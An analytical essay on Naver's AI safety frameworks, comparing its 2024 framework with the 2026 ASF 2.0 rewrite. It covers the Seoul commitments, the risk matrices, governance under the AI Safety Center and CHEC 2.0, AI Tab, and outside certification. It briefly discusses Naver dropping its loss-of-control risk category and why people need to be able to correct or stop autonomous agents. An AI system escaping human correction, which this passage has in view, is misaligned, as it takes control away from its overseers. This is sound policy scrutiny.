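Naver kept its promise to publish a safety framework. The Seoul commitments gave it until the February 2025 summit in France, and it published about eight months early. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, includes Naver's. SaferAI chose its 12 companies because they had published frameworks, and it names six others that had promised one but not produced it, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Although Naver scored 10% in SaferAI's assessment, it did better on the commitment to publish than those six.

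However, the promise covered content as well as a date. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reviewed the signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced on 19 February 2025, just after the summit, that most of the companies had failed to live up to every component of what they promised. It named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI as examples. Meta had published a framework by then, so the Midas Project was clearly asking for more than publication.

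The content of Naver's framework falls short of the commitments to different degrees. The framework does not mention security for model weights, which the commitments give as an example of a mitigation and include in the list of good practices that the signatories affirmed. This is a shortfall, although the signatories did not agree on how much detail a framework must give. Naver could argue that a "high" need for safeguards in its matrix counts as a threshold. But without a criterion for "high", outsiders cannot assess whether a model has crossed that threshold, as the commitments require. The clearest shortfall is that the framework deals only with deployment, although Naver pledged in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

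### Did Naver carry the framework out?

SaferAI and METR compared documents, so neither review shows whether Naver ran any quarterly evaluations. Counting from 17 June 2024, Naver should have evaluated its frontier models six times by the end of 2025 and eight times by the release of ASF 2.0. Naver calls HyperCLOVA X a frontier model, so those evaluations would have covered it.

Naver never promised to publish the date, model version, tests and results of each evaluation, which a useful public record would include. Its framework does not commit the company to publishing results or to warning the government of a bad one, which is why the framework got 0% for sharing results. An outsider therefore cannot tell from Naver's schedule, or from its silence about the results, whether the evaluations took place.

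Naver's better-documented safety work mostly predates the framework. The company has run an AI red team since 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily, and it published the safety tests in its HyperCLOVA X technical report two months before the framework. Naver therefore probably kept testing its models after June 2024, because it already had the staff and the habit. The earlier work is much weaker evidence that Naver tested for loss of control or sorted its products with the matrix, since neither procedure existed at the time.

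In late 2024, Naver presented the framework as one of several policies that put its ethics principles into practice. Another was the 2023 CLOVA Studio AI Code of Ethics, which applies the principles to generative AI. Naver's account describes what the policies are for but doesn't show that the framework changed any product decision.

Naver's own plans suggest that the work was incomplete. In the framework's closing chapter, Naver says it will build the framework into CHEC, its ethics consultation for new services, and "give concrete shape" to its safety governance. It extended CHEC to safety only in 2026, so for about two years product teams probably dealt with the ethics principles in a regular consultation but with the safety framework less systematically, if at all.

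Outside tests could fill part of this gap because they don't depend on what a company chooses to disclose. In one such test, a 2026 study by Korea University and KT, HyperCLOVA X THINK had the lowest rate of harmful answers to Korea-specific prompts. The study is good evidence about the model's answers on sensitive Korean subjects, but it can't show which internal procedure produced them, and the researchers did not test for loss of control.

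The South Korean government has begun to test domestic models too. MLex reported a safety evaluation in which a model from Kakao, one of Naver's main rivals, scored higher on various benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. The science ministry said the evaluation was part of an effort to build the country's ability to test high-performance AI with its own tools. It shows that a Korean company's model can undergo a government evaluation that results in a published comparison, but it provides no evidence about HyperCLOVA X.

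In the closing chapter, Naver also promises to work closely with AI safety institutes in South Korea and abroad, but does not say it will give them access to its models or let them publish what they find. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, proposed a firmer arrangement in which South Korea would amend its AI law so that the country's AI Safety Research Institute could test deployed systems in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF also wanted to replace much of the law's self-assessment and documentation for high-impact AI with measurable performance standards. Under such rules, a document's lack of detail would matter less because the institute would be judging the systems themselves.

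## The 2026 rewrite: AI Safety Center and ASF 2.0

In March 2026 Naver set up the AI Safety Center, and on 7 July it published ASF 2.0, a rewrite of the framework it had published two years earlier. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, presented the new framework at a forum in Seoul the next day. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Song said the task had grown from making a single model safe to running services that combine several models and reach tens of millions of people.

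### Three reasons for the rewrite

Naver (2026) begins with the company's strategy of building AI into the services people already use, which it calls On-Service AI. The company has launched a shopping agent and AI Tab, a conversational search service, and plans more agents for particular fields. The same model can do more harm in some services than in others. For example, an invented detail does little harm in a film recommendation but a good deal more in a purchase.

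Naver's services also now combine large and small models, some from other companies, instead of relying on one large language model for every request. Testing each model separately can miss faults in how they work together. For example, one model might screen requests for danger while another, with few safeguards of its own, answers them. Both could pass their own tests, but a dangerous request that the first model missed would still reach the second.

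The remaining reason is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. The Act defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas. These include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren. Companies that offer such systems must manage the risks, explain important results as far as they can, have people oversee the systems and document what they have done.

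The Act places separate duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. They must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents. Those duties probably do not apply to Naver yet. Naver Cloud executives said in an interview with 장 (2026), *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현*, that they would train a new cybersecurity model from scratch on 4,000 chips before a government review in February 2027. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for recent hardware, five months of non-stop training would take 4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 1.3 × 10⁷, or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is half the threshold. The same chips would reach the threshold in a little under ten months.

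### Nine types of risk

ASF 2.0 classifies risks by who could be harmed and what they could lose. Naver names three subjects of protection (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three protected values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination), which combine to give nine types of risk. Naver gives no examples, so the ones below are illustrations for a search service that can also make bookings.

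| | Life and physical safety | Economic value | Unjust discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Wrong advice about a medicine | A booking for the wrong date | Worse answers for speakers of a dialect |
| **Members of society** | Help for a user who wants to hurt somebody | A false report that a restaurant has closed | Answers that repeat a stereotype |
| **AI service ecosystem** | Unclear | Publishers lose readers to AI summaries | Rankings that unfairly bury small sellers |

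The cell is unclear because Naver doesn't define the ecosystem, which presumably means the sellers, publishers and other businesses around a service, and mentions only users and the public when it explains life and physical safety. The grid looks complete partly because Naver filled in every combination.

Privacy is a more serious omission from the three protected values. It was one of the five 2021 ethics principles from which Naver says it drew those values. A leak of personal data would count under ASF 2.0 only if it also caused one of the three listed kinds of harm. Naver has a separate privacy programme, so the omission leaves a gap in the risk assessment more than in its privacy protections.

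### From assessment to launch

Naver next places each service on an impact assessment matrix. The matrix separates the special domain, meaning areas where high-impact AI under the Act is used, from the general domain. For a service in the general domain, Naver also considers how broad its use is. The level of expected impact on the protected subjects and values then determines the response.

| Level of risk | Services | Naver's response |
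|---|---|---|
| High | Special domain, high impact | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterwards |
| Notable | Special domain with low impact, or general domain with high expected impact | Put safety measures suited to the service in place beforehand |
| Low | General domain, narrow use, low impact | Put safety measures in place, then respond to problems and improve after launch |

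A chatbot that gives a hospital's opening hours might belong to the special domain but have low impact. If it started advising patients on whether they needed to come in, its impact would be high. Naver's written explanation doesn't cover general services with many users and low impact. They probably belong at the notable level, which the matrix links with broad use because a service's impact can grow as its use expands.

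The matrix has the same weakness as the 2024 one, since Naver gives no criterion for "high" impact or "broad" use. The special domain is now more clearly defined because it rests on a statute, but the statute lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, and not dangerous knowledge. A tool for designing molecules, which was special under the 2024 framework, could fall into the general domain in 2026 unless a hospital or another listed user employed it.

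After this assessment, Naver evaluates the service's safety. It checks whether the service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output, then decides whether it "meets our safety standards". This is the closest ASF 2.0 comes to setting a condition for launch. Naver does not publish the standards or commit to withholding a service that fails them. Evaluations continue after launch at no fixed interval and draw on user complaints and feedback.

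Naver also promises to explain its use of AI in terms that suit the user. It will add an easily recognisable notice to generated content that is hard to tell from the real thing and could mislead or harm someone. The AI Basic Act already requires companies to tell users about generative AI in advance and to label realistic generated images, sound and video. The legal duty is broader than Naver's promise because it applies whether or not harm is likely.

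### The AI Safety Center and CHEC 2.0

Naver divides responsibility for this work among three layers. The teams that run services and develop models carry out ASF 2.0 under the AI Safety Center's guidance. The center, the chief responsibility officer (CRO) and a risk management working group form the second layer. As in 2024, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions.

The center is part of the CRO's organisation. Yoo Bong-seok was CRO in November 2026, according to *네이버 'AI탭', 경영시스템 국제표준 ISO·IEC 42001 획득* (박, 2026). In ASF 2.0, Naver does not name the center's head or say how many staff it has, but it says the center "maintains its independence" while supporting and training the service teams.

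The claim has some substance, because the new center answers to an executive responsible for risk, whereas the head of the Future AI Center, its counterpart in the 2024 framework, also ran Naver's AI strategy. But the new center is still part of management and helps shape the services whose safety it oversees. Naver mentions no right for the center to stop a launch or take a disagreement directly to the board.

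The AI Safety Center has replaced the Future AI Center in the structure, although the Future AI Center still has its old role in the text of the 2024 framework. Neither framework shows whether Naver closed the Future AI Center or left it with its other task of advancing the technology.

CHEC 2.0, the extended ethics consultation, connects the center to the service teams. Naver describes it as a company-wide structure that covers every AI service from planning to evaluation after launch. This settles whether all services must go through the consultation, which was unclear under the original CHEC. It is less clear how binding the consultation is, because Naver writes of "guidance" and "collaboration" and does not say what happens if teams refuse to follow the center's guidance, as they are supposed to.

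### AI Tab as a test of the procedure

Naver's main example is AI Tab, which answers questions in conversation, personalises the results and can lead to a booking or purchase. *AI Search with a Single Click in the Naver Search Bar* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver opened it to all users on 26 June 2026, after a trial version drew more than 4 million users in two months. *Naver's AI Tab Surpasses 10 Million Users* (Lee, 2026) reports that it passed 10 million monthly users a little over a month later.

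Naver says it used CHEC 2.0 to review AI Tab's safety at every stage from design to launch. But the trial version came out around late April, only a month or two after Naver set up the AI Safety Center, so much of the design work was probably done before the center existed. The center may have inherited an earlier review or reviewed design choices after they were made.

On the matrix, AI Tab looks like a general service with very broad use. That would put it at the notable level, where Naver must prepare safety measures but need not carry out the formal impact assessment it requires at the highest level. This could soon change, because Naver plans to add a health agent by the end of 2026 and health is one of the areas listed in the Act. There would be a strong case for the highest level if the agent helped people choose treatment, but not if it only found nearby clinics.

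The economic risks are easier to see, because AI Tab can help spend a user's money. In the interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), Kim Myung-joo, the director of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said that a person should approve any payment or deletion of important files before an AI agent carries it out. Kim also wanted companies to keep logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did. Naver may well follow both of these specific, checkable rules in AI Tab, but ASF 2.0 includes neither.

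The Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, reviewed AI Tab for privacy, the value missing from the nine risk types. Digital Today reported that the commission judged that Naver could operate the service legally if it met certain conditions. These included explaining clearly how users could refuse the use of their data for personalised answers, disclosing which data it used, and adding protection against leaks. The published accounts of CHEC 2.0 do not show that Naver's own review changed what the company had to do for its users, as these conditions did.

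Naver promised in ASF 2.0 to report regularly on its safety work, and the first *AI Safety Progress Report* followed ten weeks later. *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026) reports that it contains cases of ASF 2.0 applied to real services. *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (이데일리, 2026) reports 110 risks and 10,000 checks, with different risks for search, shopping and weather services.

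Those numbers measure effort, and they would be the same whether the tests found no failures or thousands. If each check was a single test and Naver spread them evenly, every risk got about 91. Even if all 91 went well, the true failure rate could still be around 3% (dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a rough upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean many failures on a service with 10 million users. It would be more useful to know the failure rate for each risk, who ran the tests and what Naver changed as a result.

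### What Naver dropped

| | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main object of assessment | AI systems, especially models | Services, including combinations of models |
| Loss of control | One of two risk categories | No category |
| Misuse | Names biochemical weapons | Part of the nine service risks, with no mention of weapons |
| Timing of evaluations | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in capability | Before and after launch, with no interval |
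| Strictest outcome | Do not deploy | Assess before launch, then keep evaluating |
| Limits on access | Authorised users only, for some special systems | None |
| Procedure for services | A plan to extend CHEC | CHEC 2.0 |
| Final decision | Board or its risk committee | Board or its risk committee |
| Reports to the public | No commitment | Regular progress reports |

ASF 2.0 is a better guide than the 2024 framework for a team about to launch a shopping agent, because it covers harm to people who never use the service, faults that arise between models, and problems that appear only after launch. But it is a weaker policy on severe risks. Naver has removed the fixed interval that earned the 2024 framework one of its best marks from SaferAI. It has also removed the ban on deployment, which was the only outcome that resembled the Seoul promise to give up a model in the extreme case.

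Naver's stated reasons explain the additions much better than they explain the cuts. It writes that it is "no longer enough to consider the safety of an AI model alone", which is an argument for testing services as well as models. It also notes near the end of ASF 2.0 that AI services are starting to reason and act autonomously within the limits users set. If anything, this autonomy makes it more important to ask whether people can correct or stop such a system.

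Still, there is a reasonable case for dropping the loss-of-control category. It never had a published test behind it, so Naver gave up a heading and a timetable but perhaps little actual protection. Naver's business has also changed. *If You Don't Know, Just Ask* (Lee, 2026) describes AI Tab as a bet on combining Naver's own services and data rather than competing with the largest technology companies over general-purpose models. A company in that position could reasonably focus on preventing wrong bookings and bad health advice.

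But Naver does not make this case in ASF 2.0, which does not mention the Seoul commitments. Those commitments require reasons for such changes. Naver explained the move to services but gave no reason for removing loss of control, the quarterly evaluations or the ban on deployment, so it has not met the requirement on those three points.

It is slightly unclear whether the 2024 framework still applies. Naver now calls it "ASF Beta", and in August 2026 Naver's AI safety page offered only ASF 2.0 for download, though the older document was still on the company's website. ASF 2.0 does not state that the old rules have lapsed, but they probably have, because Naver presents ASF 2.0 as the updated version and has reorganised its governance around it. A customer relying on the quarterly evaluations would therefore be relying on a rule that Naver no longer presents as current.

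### Self-checks and outside verification

Early news reports on ASF 2.0 by Lee and 박 gave Naver's explanation of the changes without comment from an outside expert. By October the discussion in South Korea had turned to who should check AI systems. In *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은*, 유 (2026) reported that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind were leading a shift from self-checks towards external verification, and that Naver and Kakao were combining the two.

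Naver's strongest outside evidence came a month later, on 3 November, when it announced that AI Tab had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certification company LRQA examined Naver as both AI producer and service provider. According to Park, the procedures behind the certificate include N-ARTI, a company-wide system for identifying and classifying risks, and N-ASET, a safety evaluation tool. LRQA also singled out CHEC 2.0 as good practice, and Yoo said Naver would extend the same controls to its other agents.

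A certifier checks whether an organisation has and uses the procedures the standard requires, whereas SaferAI and METR compared documents. The certificate is therefore decent evidence that CHEC 2.0 is used in practice. However, it covers only one service, and a management standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers, so a company can follow a sound procedure and still launch a product that fails too often.

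Tests by a public body would fill that gap, but the AI Safety Institute depends on companies' cooperation. Kim said that companies will not let the institute in just because it wants to evaluate them, and that getting access to models before release is a task for diplomacy and legislation. The institute only supplies evidence, and the company or the government decides whether to launch. Kim named Kakao and the National Assembly, but not Naver, among the bodies whose AI the institute had helped assess before use. Naver lists the institute as a partner in ASF 2.0 but does not promise it any access.

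*'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reported in June that the institute would gradually publish the results of its model evaluations, which it had kept private since it opened in November 2024. The institute has also asked the government for a shared test facility, cut off from outside networks, where companies could safely try out risky agents. If Naver submitted a model under those conditions, outsiders could see test results that the company had not chosen.

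Naver's cybersecurity model will be the hardest case for ASF 2.0. The government selected Naver Cloud for the project on 3 September 2026, ahead of SK Telecom. Naver will build a model that concentrates on defence, while LG AI Research builds one that finds weaknesses and plans attacks, and the two will train against each other. 장 puts Naver's model at about 300 billion parameters, while Han (2026), in *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive*, puts both models in the 700-billion class. After the project ends, the partners intend to develop the models to both attack and defend.

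Naver has said more about outside checks on this model than on most of its others. Universities and the Financial Security Institute will evaluate its performance and safety, and Naver plans further verification by bodies such as the National Security Research Institute. The Financial Security Institute belongs to the consortium building the model, so its evaluation will be only partly external. Verification by the National Security Research Institute would be more independent.

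The 2024 matrix would probably have kept such a model out of use, which is too strict for a tool meant to protect power stations and banks. ASF 2.0 is too lenient. The model's ability to break into computers would not place it in the special domain, though use by a power company would, because energy is on the Act's list. Even at the highest level of risk, Naver would have to assess the model's impact before launch and keep evaluating it afterward, but ASF 2.0 doesn't specify any result that would keep the model out of use.
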